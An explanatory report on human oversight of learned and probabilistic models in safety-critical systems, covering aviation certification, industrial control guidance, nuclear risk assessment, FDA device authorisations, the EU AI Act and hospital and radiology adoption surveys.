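# Human oversight and the scope of probabilistic models in safety-critical systems

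## What oversight and probabilistic models mean in safety-critical work

Human oversight of automated systems means that people watch what a machine does and have some way to correct or stop it. The practice is older than artificial intelligence. Operators have supervised autopilots, refineries and power grids for decades. It matters again because hospitals, carmakers, utilities and armed forces now use models learned from data, which make kinds of mistakes that older control equipment does not. Where a mistake can kill, someone has to decide which tasks to give the model and what a person overseeing it can realistically do.

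A safety-critical system is one whose failure can cause death, serious injury or major damage. An airliner's flight controls and an insulin pump are safety-critical, but the airline's booking software is not, even if an outage would be expensive. Operational technology refers to the computers that control physical processes, such as those in power plants, water works and railways. Much, but not all, of it is safety-critical.

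### How rare a failure has to be

Nobody can build a machine that never fails, so regulators and standards bodies set the failure rates they will tolerate. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of large aircraft, sets lower rates for more harmful failures. A "major" failure, which significantly cuts safety margins, may occur on the order of once in 100,000 flight hours. A "hazardous" failure, which may kill a few people, may occur on the order of once in ten million hours. A "catastrophic" failure, which causes multiple deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft, may occur on the order of once in a billion hours, the best-known figure of this kind. As a rule, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

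The billion has a humble origin. In the 1960s British regulators working on Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They guessed that a tenth of these came from the aircraft's systems, and later assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred distinct ways for its systems to fail catastrophically. Dividing the allowance equally gives

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

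At least two of those inputs are round-number guesses. The FAA keeps the resulting number because aircraft certified under it have had an acceptable record, but warns that it is not an accident-rate goal. The number also covers only hazards that can be analyzed statistically, such as parts wearing out. Engineers cannot test every state of a complex system, so for design errors the FAA accepts "development assurance" instead. Developers write down requirements, check that the design meets them, and work more rigorously the worse a failure would be. A learned model fits this process poorly because nobody wrote down the rules it follows.

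Process industries such as refining and chemicals start from a different quantity, the amount by which a protective device must reduce a risk. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard 61511 (IEC, 2003) defined four safety integrity levels. At level 1, a valve that must shut when pressure gets too high may fail between one in ten and one in a hundred times it is needed, and each further level is ten times stricter. The equipment maker Pepperl+Fuchs gives the maximum for level 4 as one dangerous failure per 10,000 times the device is needed.

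Suppose pressure in a vessel would rise out of control once in ten years, and the owner will tolerate a rupture once in 5,000 years. The valve must cut the risk by a factor of 500, so it may fail on at most one demand in 500, which is level 2. For functions that work continuously, the levels are based on the rate of dangerous failures per hour, which is lowest at level 4, between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸. The IEC tells engineers to avoid level 4 where they reasonably can, and to consider making the process itself safer.

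Under the same standard, engineers can credit the plant's ordinary control system with reducing risk by a factor of less than ten, unless they build it to the full standard. Faults in that system must not compromise the protective functions. This separation allows a learned model to tune the process while a fixed trip protects the plant.

Whether a risk is tolerable also depends on the cost of reducing it. In its since-withdrawn *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covered major accident hazards, Britain's Health and Safety Executive sorted risks into intolerable, broadly acceptable, and a band between them where the risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable". In that band, an operator must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The agency valued an avoided death at about £1.65 million in 2008 and mentioned a suggested upper limit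 of ten times the benefit. On those figures, an operator could be required to spend up to £16.5 million on a measure expected to save one life.

### Probabilistic models and deterministic logic

Deterministic logic consists of fixed rules, such as "if pressure exceeds 12 bar, close the valve", that give the same output for the same input and that an engineer can check case by case. A probabilistic model gives an estimate that is right with some probability. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that examines head CT scans for fresh bleeding, highlights suspect regions and attaches a probability. Developers fit a learned tool of this kind to past scans rather than writing a rule for what bleeding looks like, and the evidence that it works is a count of its hits and misses.

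Many trained networks return the same answer every time for the same scan, but they still count as probabilistic because nobody can tell from the answer alone whether it is right. Large language models usually add randomness by sampling their words. A model can be wrong even when every component is working, whereas a sensor gives a false reading because something broke.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 scans, 50 show bleeding. The tool catches 90% of the bleeds and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy scans. It therefore flags 45 real cases and 95 false ones, so about two-thirds of its flags are false. A supervising doctor who stops looking at unflagged scans will miss the other 5 patients with bleeding. Someone has to choose the threshold for a flag, because lowering it catches more bleeds but produces more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse.

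Estimates of a model's uncertainty can help human oversight to a degree. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes conformal prediction, which produces a set of possible answers that contains the true one with a chosen minimum probability. The system proceeds by itself if the set contains one answer, and a person chooses if there are several. The guarantee holds on average over many cases and depends on new cases resembling the old ones.

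### Autonomy without learning, learning without autonomy

Autonomy concerns how much a system does before any person agrees to it, while learning concerns where its behaviour came from. A system can have either without the other, though people often confuse the two. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, notes that automated decisions can run on predefined rules with no AI at all. Boeing's MCAS, the software that pushed down the nose of the 737 MAX before two fatal crashes, acted by itself on fixed rules, and driverless metros do not need learned models either. An AI tool that suggests a category for a mammogram gets its behaviour from data, but a radiologist decides. A self-driving taxi is both autonomous and learned, and a pressure gauge is neither.

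A good safety record for rule-based automation is only weak evidence that a learned system with the same freedom to act would be safe. The MCAS crashes are no evidence about learned systems, because MCAS was rule-based.

### Roles and forms of supervision

Models have roughly five roles in safety-critical work. As an offline design aid, a model helps engineers before the system goes into operation. In an advisory role, it informs or recommends, and a person or another system decides. In a triage role, it sorts cases to determine which ones a person examines. Under bounded control, it acts directly, but only within limits that a separate mechanism enforces. One such mechanism is a runtime monitor, which checks the model's outputs during operation and can override them. Under direct control, the model acts without a separate mechanism to enforce limits.

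Human oversight takes four forms. In approval before action, often called "human in the loop", the system acts only after a person approves. In supervision with veto, or "human on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. In assistance on request, a person helps only when the system signals that it is uncertain or cannot continue. In review afterwards, people check all decisions, or a sample of them, after they have taken effect.

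The air traffic and CT examples below follow cases that Gaube and colleagues worked through; the others are illustrations.

| Role of the model | Approval before action | Supervision with veto | Assistance on request | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline design aid | Engineers approve a model-computed table of avoidance manoeuvres before any aircraft carries it | – | – | Engineers compare a part's predicted wear with its wear in service |
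| Advisory | An air traffic controller accepts, changes or rejects a suggested flight path | – | – | A senior radiologist audits diagnoses that colleagues made with a CT tool |
| Triage | – | A nurse watches a model-ordered waiting list and can move a patient up | The model settles clear images and passes doubtful ones to a doctor | Doctors reread a sample of the scans that the model sorted out as normal |
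| Bounded control | – | An insulin pump adjusts doses below a fixed maximum, and the wearer can suspend it | A cooling controller works between fixed temperatures and alerts an operator near a limit | A clinic goes through a month of pump records and resets the maximum |
| Direct control | – | A safety driver sits in a self-driving test car, ready to brake | A driverless taxi contacts a remote worker at a blocked road | Engineers study recordings of a car's hard braking |

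Some cells are empty because the combinations are logically impossible. A controller that needs a person's consent for every action is an adviser, and a system that only advises takes no actions for a person to veto. The distinction between the last two rows is less firm, because outsiders often cannot tell whether a separate mechanism or the model itself enforces a system's limits.

Most real systems fall into several cells at once. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from "systemic" oversight, in which developers look for trends across many cases and retrain the model, and from compliance oversight, in which officers enforce rules and contracts. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues report the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg's reading that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be overseen during use by someone able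 to intervene. On this reading, the Act covers only some of the activities that people call oversight.

### The older scales

Engineers have classified automation by level for half a century. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and set out ten levels for dividing control between person and computer. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) gave the list its familiar form in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it. At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it acts and ignores the person.

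More importantly, they applied the scale separately to four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The CT tool is highly automated in analysis but hardly at all in action, a difference that would be lost in a single number.

Carmakers and regulators mostly classify driving automation using the levels set by SAE International, an engineering standards body. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches. At level 3, the driver may look away but must take over on request. At level 4, the car needs no driver within its operational design domain, the stated conditions (places, weather, speeds) in which it may operate. At level 5, it needs no driver anywhere.

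All these scales describe who is supposed to do what. The EDPS points out that, whatever the label, a decision is in effect automated if a person accepts a recommendation mainly because a machine made it. Psychologists call the underlying tendency automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output when other available evidence indicates it is wrong.

### What a supervisor needs

In one recent framework, Sterz and colleagues argue that a supervisor is effective if and only if four conditions hold: causal power (some action would avert the harm), epistemic access (the supervisor knows of the danger and the remedy), self-control (the supervisor can carry the remedy through) and fitting intentions (the supervisor wants to). A supervisor whose stop button does nothing lacks causal power. Someone watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles may lack self-control if the job is so dull that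 any normal person's mind would wander. For fitting intentions, the EDPS cites Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, in which welfare staff could in theory override automated debt notices, but managers wanted volume.

For anyone designing a control room, this comes down to information, authority, time and competence. Gaube and colleagues ask whether the relevant cues reach the supervisor, whether the supervisor notices and correctly interprets them, whether he or she has the permission and skill to act, and whether any intervention is feasible at that moment. Time is the least forgiving of these. Supervision in real time can prevent a harm only if

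time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until harm.

A form of supervision that works in one setting can be useless in another because people have different amounts of time to respond. A car at 108 km/h covers 60 metres in two seconds, while a radiologist may have minutes and an auditor may have weeks.

Sterz and colleagues define "effective" oversight by the supervisor's situation, while Gaube and colleagues judge it by whether harm becomes rarer or milder. The second test is harder to pass and more useful for safety, since a well-placed supervisor can still miss things. Both frameworks propose what should matter, but neither is experimental evidence or shows how often people in real jobs have it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that designers cannot rule out bad intentions but can make good ones more likely by making the work motivating.

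Aviation arrived at much the same list in a different way. In its safety calculation, a manufacturer may count on the crew to cope with a failure, but the FAA then considers the information the pilots get, the complexity of the action and their response time. It gives no credit for a rescue that takes exceptional skill or strength, so the calculation treats human supervision as a component with its own limits.

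### Kinds of evidence

Evidence on whether such arrangements work is scattered, and each kind has limits. Rules and approval records show what regulators permit, while surveys of hospitals, grids and nuclear plants better show what people use. Few other learned systems have produced as much operating data as driverless cars, and armed forces publish far less. Statistical theory shows that no amount of testing can prove more than a certain level of safety, which is one reason engineers build limits around a model instead of relying on its test scores. Clinical trials can measure whether patients fare better. Experiments on supervisors isolate causes, though often in artificial settings. Accident investigations reconstruct real failures in detail but cover only cases that went wrong. Legal, economic and historical studies examine why one industry trusts a model with a task that another keeps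 for people.

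## Rules and approval records: what regulators allow

Regulators already let learned models do a good deal in safety-critical work, mostly advising, sorting cases, or acting where a failure would not by itself kill anyone. They draw the boundary in different ways. Europe's aviation regulator looks at how much authority a model has and how much harm its failure could do. Cyber security agencies classify industrial uses by how close the model is to the machinery. The US nuclear regulator relies on rules it wrote before modern AI, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices one at a time, each for a stated purpose.

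### Aviation: authority and harm

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out an unusually detailed scheme for classifying AI systems in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. The scheme has three levels, each divided in two. The paper is guidance for applicants, not law.

| EASA level | What the system does | What the person does | Closest form of supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
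| 1A | Presents or enhances information | Decides and acts | None needed, since the system takes no action |
| 1B | Helps the person choose a decision or action | Decides and acts | Approval before action |
| 2A | Carries out its share of a task, cooperating with the person | Directs the system and can override it at any time | Supervision with veto |
| 2B | Works jointly with the person towards a shared goal | Directs the system and can override it at any time | Supervision with veto |
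| 3A | Decides and acts | Monitors from a distance and safeguards the operation | Supervision with veto, or assistance on request |
| 3B | Decides and acts | Nothing during the operation | Review afterwards at most |

EASA also limits the use of learned components according to the harm their failure could cause. Aircraft makers assign each piece of software or hardware an assurance level based on the worst effect of its failure: A for catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor and E for none. For now, EASA will not accept learned components at A or B, and it will accept models that found their patterns in unlabelled data only at D. In the FAA's terms, the cutoff between C and B separates failures that significantly reduce safety margins from failures that may kill people.

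The two limits work independently. A display that only shows pilots where the runway is in thick fog belongs to level 1, because the pilots do the flying. But they have no way to check the display, and a wrong picture could kill everyone on board. A system that steers an aircraft slowly along a taxiway has more authority but could do less harm.

Manufacturers can ordinarily give a component a lower assurance level if an independent component backs it up. EASA does not allow this reduction for items inside a learned component. On a plain reading, an engineer cannot use a runtime monitor to justify level C for a neural network in a function whose failure would be catastrophic.

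EASA says it set the cap because it has little operating experience with such components and because nobody has yet worked out how an applicant would meet some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. It promises to revisit the limit as experience accumulates. The cap therefore reflects missing evidence. EASA has no accepted way to tell whether neural networks are too dangerous for level A, and it has not found that they are.

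*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes how the FAA reached a similar position by a different route. EASA wrote general guidance first, while the FAA prefers to learn from individual projects. The paper's main example is a function that recommends a cruising altitude, made by Collins Aerospace, an equipment maker. A compact neural network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the function is rated only level D. Collins submitted the network's design and operating conditions, a description of its training data, and test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed in a formal "issue paper" how this material would count as evidence, and the FAA did not relax its usual requirements for the network.

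Cofer works for Collins, so this is partly the applicant's own account. Collins also chose the function because little could go wrong. The case shows that a neural network can get through the existing process, but it is weak evidence of how the FAA would treat one that flies the aircraft.

### What "learning assurance" asks for

Two standard methods of development assurance fail when the software is a neural network. The first is tracing the software to written requirements, which engineers can do for a line of code but not for an individual weight. The second is checking that tests have exercised all of the code. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test can achieve 100% coverage of a network, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree.

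EASA's replacement is "learning assurance", a set of planned steps to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process and that the component meets its requirements on new data. For a camera-based landing aid, the work would go roughly as follows.

1. Engineers define the operational design domain. For a camera this includes brightness, contrast and the blur that vibration causes. The domain can be narrower than the aircraft's own, so the aid might have to stay off in weather in which the aircraft may still fly.
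2. They write requirements for the component. Some would apply to any equipment, but others are particular to learned models, such as detecting inputs from outside the domain.
3. They set standards for the data: where it came from, how accurately people labelled it, whether anything could have corrupted it, and whether it covers the domain. They keep three independent sets, for training, for tuning and for the final test.
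4. They train the model and estimate how well it will generalise. EASA wants a quantified bound, meaning a statement of the form "true error ≤ measured error + margin" that holds with a stated confidence.
5. They freeze the model, move it to the aircraft's computer and show that the conversion has not degraded it. Training usually happens on powerful machines with software unsuited to an aircraft.
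6. They test it on the data they held back, including rare conditions and small disturbances, and integrate it with the rest of the aircraft under the conventional process.
7. Once it is in service, recorded data lets them look for drift, a loss of accuracy as the world moves away from the training data.

Steps 3 and 4 matter most. A data set can be complete only for the conditions that somebody thought to list, so training and testing would both miss an unlisted kind of glare on a wet runway. A bound from step 4 also provides little information about conditions that the test data did not represent.

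Regulators disagree about how much such a process is worth. A joint European and American committee has been drafting an industry standard on similar lines. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA worries that the draft focuses too much on how developers work and too little on the resulting model. The agency wants applicants to set requirements for the trained model itself, such as its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input and its behaviour outside the domain. Both sides have a point, since a careful team can still produce a bad model, and a careless team's model can score very well because test images leaked into the training set. The committee planned to release the standard in mid-2026 for levels C and D only, because it had not agreed on A or B.

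### From guidance to aviation law

EASA took a first step towards binding rules in November 2025 with a proposal, NPA 2025-07, that contains general specifications for trustworthy AI drafted in response to the EU's AI Act. In comments for Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the agency said the proposal keeps an initial limit on criticality and bars continuous learning in safety-related systems. A model that kept learning in service would soon differ from the one the regulator assessed. Developers may instead retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a documented change process. The FAA similarly distinguishes "learned" AI, which it is prepared to consider, from "learning" AI, which it is not considering at first.

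The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that people must remain the sole decision-makers. It cautioned against rules that could give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. EASA's level 2 would grant such authority, since it lets a system decide and act under human oversight. The pilots' best argument is that a crew cannot supervise a system whose reasoning it cannot follow, particularly one that may invent an answer outside its domain without warning. But airliners already carry rule-based systems that act without crew approval. The association also wants regulators to hold AI to the same standards as other aircraft systems, and a complete ban on AI authority would be stricter than those standards.

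A second proposal is meant to adapt the general specifications to particular fields such as flight operations and air traffic control. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) scheduled it for the first quarter of 2026. By September it had not appeared, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, and EASA had not yet published its responses to comments on the first proposal, whose comment period closed in March. On 2 December, EASA's public list of consultations showed no AI proposal among its entries since July. EASA had planned final decisions on both proposals for 2027, but the second decision now looks likely to be late.

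EASA's technical work is ahead of its rulemaking. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a draft of its next concept paper, which extends to level 3 and to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The draft also covers operations in which the responsible person is remote or absent. It explores these uses but does not authorize them. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve any level 2 or 3A system before 2035, and expects to approve the first 3B systems only in 2050.

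In a September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) also cautioned that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggested asking applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations. For software tools that aviation organisations use in their own work, it proposed that a tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but does need it if people rely on the output without such a check.

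### Industrial control: distance from the machinery

No single body like EASA certifies each component across all power plants and water works, and much of what exists for AI is advice. In December 2025 CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cyber security agencies, issued guidance on AI in operational technology with seven partner bodies, including the FBI and the British, Canadian and German cyber security agencies. The guidance groups its examples by the layers of the Purdue model, a standard picture of an industrial network with the machinery at the bottom and the offices at the top.

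| Layer | What is there | Examples of AI use | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, motors | The equipment supplies data for training models | None |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models detect anomalies, balance loads or help to keep a known safe state | Advisory or bounded control |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or line | Models look for early signs of faulty equipment and alert operators | Advisory |
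| 3 | Supervision of a whole site | Models predict maintenance needs and recommend actions to operators | Advisory |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Language models and AI agents improve workflows; other models analyse exported plant data and look for intruders | Mostly offline or advisory |

The last column is an interpretation, since the agencies do not classify roles this way. They say that predictive models typically work in layers 0 to 3 and large language models in layers 4 and 5, often on data that has left the control network. The examples include both established and potential uses, so the table does not show how many plants use models in these ways.

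The agencies say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they can fabricate plausible but false answers. The sentence refers to AI "such as" language models, so it is unclear whether it also covers small classifiers. The entry for layer 1 suggests that it does not, or not entirely, since that entry includes models that help to maintain a safe state. The most sensible reading is that a small model may adjust a process within limits, while fixed logic or a person decides whether to shut down for safety. That would match the process industries' standard, which separates ordinary control from protective functions.

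For models that take active control, the agencies warn that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently. They suggest error checks that keep an AI agent's outputs within expected bounds, and tell owners to build in failsafe mechanisms. The fallback is often a human operator, and the agencies worry that workers who have relied on a model for years may no longer be able to run the plant by hand when the model fails. They recommend that plants keep training people to operate manually and to check the model against other evidence, such as a temperature sensor, a voltage reading or their own eyes and ears. Keeping workers fully able to run the plant by hand reduces the labour savings expected from AI, which is easy to leave out of the business case.

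In a fictional case from the guidance, a company wants a model to predict failures of an industrial generator 30 days in advance. The stated risk is that a wrong prediction leads the company to replace equipment too early. This leaves out the opposite error, a failure that the model does not predict. Such an error would do little extra harm if technicians kept up their routine inspections, but a great deal if the company had cut inspections because it trusted the model.

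### Nuclear power: probabilities that inform a decision

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has so far seen little need for separate rules for AI. Between June 2023 and October 2024, NRC staff reviewed the agency's regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. They concluded that the framework can generally accommodate AI, although some areas may need clarification. The agency's web pages now mostly call the technology "super intelligence". According to NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), the new term follows a presidential order of September 2026 and refers to the same systems as before.

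The finding that the existing rules are sufficient means that a utility can bring an AI application under them. It does not establish whether a learned model in a reactor's safety equipment would pass. The NRC's own projects are more modest. It is studying with French and German partners how language-processing software could classify reports of events at nuclear plants while experts keep the final judgment. It has also funded research on using machine learning to plan inspections.

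Nuclear regulators do have long experience with another kind of probabilistic model. In probabilistic risk assessment, which came to prominence with the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, analysts trace the sequences of failures that could damage a reactor's core and estimate how often each would occur. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 50 years, both backup generators fail in one such event in 1,000, and engineers then fail to restore power in time in one case in ten. The estimated frequency of core damage by this route is

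0.02 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per year,

or once in 500,000 years. Adding up all the sequences gives the plant's total core damage frequency.

The NRC calls its use of these numbers "risk-informed" rather than "risk-based". Its Regulatory Guide 1.174, first issued in 1998, applies when a utility wants to change the terms of its licence. An increase in core damage frequency of less than 10⁻⁶ per year counts as very small. The NRC will consider an increase between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ per year if the plant's total core damage frequency is below 10⁻⁴ per year, and will not normally consider a larger one.

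Suppose a utility wants permission to keep a backup generator out of service for 14 days at a time instead of 3, and its analysts estimate that core damage frequency would rise from 2.00 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.04 × 10⁻⁵ per year. The increase, 4 × 10⁻⁷, is very small by the guide's standard. The utility must still meet the regulations, preserve several independent layers of protection, keep adequate safety margins and monitor the effects of the change. A low risk estimate cannot make up for a missing layer of protection, partly because analysts may have left an accident sequence out of the calculation.

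This is a useful but limited precedent for letting a probabilistic model influence a decision without making it. Engineers build a risk assessment by hand and can dispute any branch of it, but nobody can examine a neural network that way. The people who use the assessment also have weeks or months to argue about it. The precedent therefore supports using models to advise on slow decisions, but not relying on a learned model that must shut down a reactor within seconds.

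### Medicine: what the FDA register counts

The FDA's public register of AI-enabled medical devices authorised for sale listed 1,430 devices at the end of 2025, roughly three-quarters of them for radiology. Scans are digital and plentiful, and doctors' existing readings can be used as training labels.

Most of the devices perform narrower tasks than the phrase "medical AI" suggests. Singh and colleagues classified 1,016 authorisations by function in *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (2025) and found that the most common use was quantitative image analysis, such as measuring or outlining an organ. A doctor then interprets the measurement. The FDA has also authorised a few devices that report a result without a doctor interpreting it.

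Software that moves urgent scans up the list falls between these. Under the FDA's regulation for this category, the software may notify a specialist that a scan looks urgent, but it may not remove any scan from the queue, and the usual reading remains the default for every patient. This is a weaker form of triage than one in which the model determines which scans a doctor sees at all. In the earlier example of 1,000 head scans, a doctor would still read the scans of the five patients whose bleeding the tool missed, but no sooner than before. That protection depends on doctors continuing to read the unflagged scans with the same care.

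Most makers seek authorisation through a route called 510(k), in which they show that a new device is about as safe and effective as one already on the market. They can often do this by measuring how accurately the software reads stored scans, without following any patients. Researchers who examined 1,357 authorised devices found that only 3 had been tested for their effect on patient outcomes. The lack of such tests doesn't mean the other 1,354 are harmful or useless, but the approval record supports a claim such as "this tool finds bleeding" much better than "patients live longer in hospitals that use it".

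It is harder than it should be to establish whether any authorised device runs on a large language model. In October 2023 the FDA said it had authorised none. In 2025 it said it would look for a way to tag devices that contain such models, which implies that its register did not identify them.

The register is also a poor guide to what hospitals use. An authorised device may have no customers, and much software needs no authorisation. In 2016 Congress exempted certain programs that advise doctors, provided that the doctor can independently review the basis for the advice and the program does not analyse medical images. Many tools that draft clinical notes also fall outside the FDA's definition of a device, so a hospital could use language models routinely without any of them appearing in the register.

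### The EU's duty of human oversight

The EU's AI Act goes further than any of these regimes in making human oversight itself a legal requirement. Article 14 obliges suppliers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, supervisors must be able to

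- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

A separate article requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Together, these duties come close to the conditions for effective supervision that Sterz and colleagues set out, with two gaps. The Act's requirement for a stop button cannot guarantee that a supervisor will have time to press it, and nobody has explained how a supervisor is to "remain aware" of automation bias while handling hundreds of routine cases a week.

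These duties do not yet apply because an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. According to IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that already fall under EU safety law. The listed uses include safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas and electricity. The Act applies to aircraft through aviation law instead, so EASA is writing its own version of the requirements.

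Even once in force, Article 14 would reveal little about whether oversight works. The Act requires suppliers to declare how accurate a high-risk system is, but it sets no minimum rate at which the people overseeing it must catch errors and does not require anyone to measure that rate. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons is just as open-ended, calling for "appropriate levels of human judgment". A company could supply the manual, the training and the stop button, satisfy an inspector on every point, and still have a supervisor who approves whatever appears on the screen.

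## Surveys and inventories: what hospitals, grids and nuclear plants use

Some sectors have much better evidence than others about which models organisations run. US hospitals fill in a national questionnaire every year, whereas much of what utilities and nuclear engineers publish is white papers, slides and expert accounts that describe uses without counting them.

### Hospitals

The American Hospital Association sends its technology questionnaire to hospital chief executives, but the chief information officer typically answers it. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 2024 round, which had a response rate of 51%. Among hospitals that gave a definite answer, 71% had predictive models built into their electronic health records, up from 66% a year earlier. The figure was 86% for hospitals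 in a multi-hospital system and 37% for independent ones.

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) used answers from 2,203 hospitals in the 2025 survey round, which had a 55% response rate. Of these hospitals, 69% used predictive models and 77% used generative AI such as large language models. The roles in the table are an interpretation, since the questionnaire did not classify uses by role.

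| Use in 2025 | Share of hospitals | Likely role |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting notes from recorded consultations | 73% | Advisory, if the clinician checks the note |
| Predicting inpatients' risks, such as sepsis | 70% | Advisory |
| Finding high-risk outpatients for follow-up | 59% | Triage |
| Helping to interpret medical images | 55% | Advisory or triage |
| Recommending treatments | 41% | Advisory |
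| Monitoring health, for example through wearables | 39% | Advisory or triage |
| Writing discharge summaries | 34% | Advisory, if the clinician checks the summary |
| Summarising charts when nurses change shift | 33% | Advisory |

Hospitals have therefore adopted language models largely for paperwork, which the FDA's register mostly does not cover. Some of that paperwork affects safety. If a shift-change summary leaves out an allergy, the incoming nurse may have no reason to look for it in the full chart. The questions behind these figures covered what a hospital used and who developed it, but not who reviews each output, so the results provide little information about human oversight.

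Richwine and colleagues counted as "predictive AI" both learned models and older formulas such as APACHE IV, which estimates an intensive-care patient's risk of dying. Some of the 69% may therefore use no machine learning. The 2024 and 2025 rounds are also not directly comparable. For models built into the health record, the figure was 71% in 2024 and 57% in 2025, but the first excludes hospitals that answered "don't know" and the second counts them as not using a model. The difference may therefore not reflect a fall in use.

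Hospital use of generative AI tools built into the health record roughly doubled in a year, from 32% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. Richwine and colleagues compare the 32% with their figure of 77%, which overstates the growth because the 77% isn't limited to those built-in tools.

A model that worked well elsewhere may do badly on local patients, so it matters whether hospitals check. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 head scans showed bleeding, and about a third of the tool's flags were correct. Suppose another hospital scans more people with minor injuries, and only 10 of its 1,000 scans show bleeding. With the same error rates, the tool would flag 9 patients with bleeding and 99 without. Only one flag in twelve would be correct, and doctors there would have good reason to start ignoring the tool.

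In 2024, 82% of US hospitals that used predictive models had checked at least some of them for accuracy, and 74% had checked for bias. Only 71% had checked most or all of their models for accuracy, and 57% for bias. Since 71% of all US hospitals used predictive models, this suggests that about half both used them and had checked most or all of them for accuracy (0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5). Chang and colleagues also report that 15% of the hospitals using models did not know whether anyone had checked them for accuracy, and 21% did not know about bias, even though the respondent was meant to be the person who knew most about the hospital's technology. Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to report local checks, and they probably have the fewest staff to notice a failing model.

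### Radiologists and the cost of checking

The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* is the best recent survey of radiology. It covers the clinical directors of all the UK's radiology departments, so low response is not a problem. Three-quarters of departments used AI, up from 69% in 2024. AI helped interpret images in 58% of departments, helped acquire them in 41%, and moved urgent scans up the queue in 26%.

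The directors saw little effect on workload. Among departments using AI for interpretation, 13% said it reduced radiologists' workload, 15% said it increased their workload, and the rest saw no change. Among those using AI to prioritise scans, 23% reported less work. One radiologist told the college that a stroke tool slowed reporting because its output had to be checked and was often wrong, which then had to be explained in the report.

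Cancer centres had a very different experience with software that outlines tumours and organs before radiotherapy. According to the Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*, 81% of centres used AI to plan treatment, and 76% of those said it reduced their workload. An oncologist still checks the outlines, but correcting an outline is probably much quicker than drawing one by hand. By contrast, a radiologist has to read the scan to check a tool's interpretation of it. If an interpretation tool saved a great deal of time, a safety manager would want to know whether radiologists were still reading the scans properly.

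These are directors' impressions over twelve months, not measurements, and some departments had only just installed their tools. The college also has an interest, since it campaigns for more radiologists. Other surveys had similar findings on workload. *Current State of Artificial Intelligence Adoption and Implementation in Neuroradiology Departments* (Wintermark, Allen and colleagues, 2026) found that 81% of the US departments surveyed used AI, mainly for stroke, and that respondents saw minimal effect on workload. The European Society of Radiology's *Survey of ESR members looks at radiologists' practical experience with AI* summarises an older European survey, in which about 23% of those using AI for diagnosis reported a significant reduction in workload.

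Many surveys of individual doctors are much weaker. For *Assessing Artificial Intelligence in Breast Imaging*, Nenow, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026) wrote to 2,264 members of a breast-imaging society in May 2024 and received 162 replies, 90 of them (55.6%) from members who used AI to detect possible cancers. The true share among all 2,264 could be anywhere from 4%, if no one else used it, to 97%, if everyone else did. Neither extreme is plausible, but the replies alone cannot narrow the range. AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice* describes another survey of the same society, which drew 215 replies and put use at about 47%.

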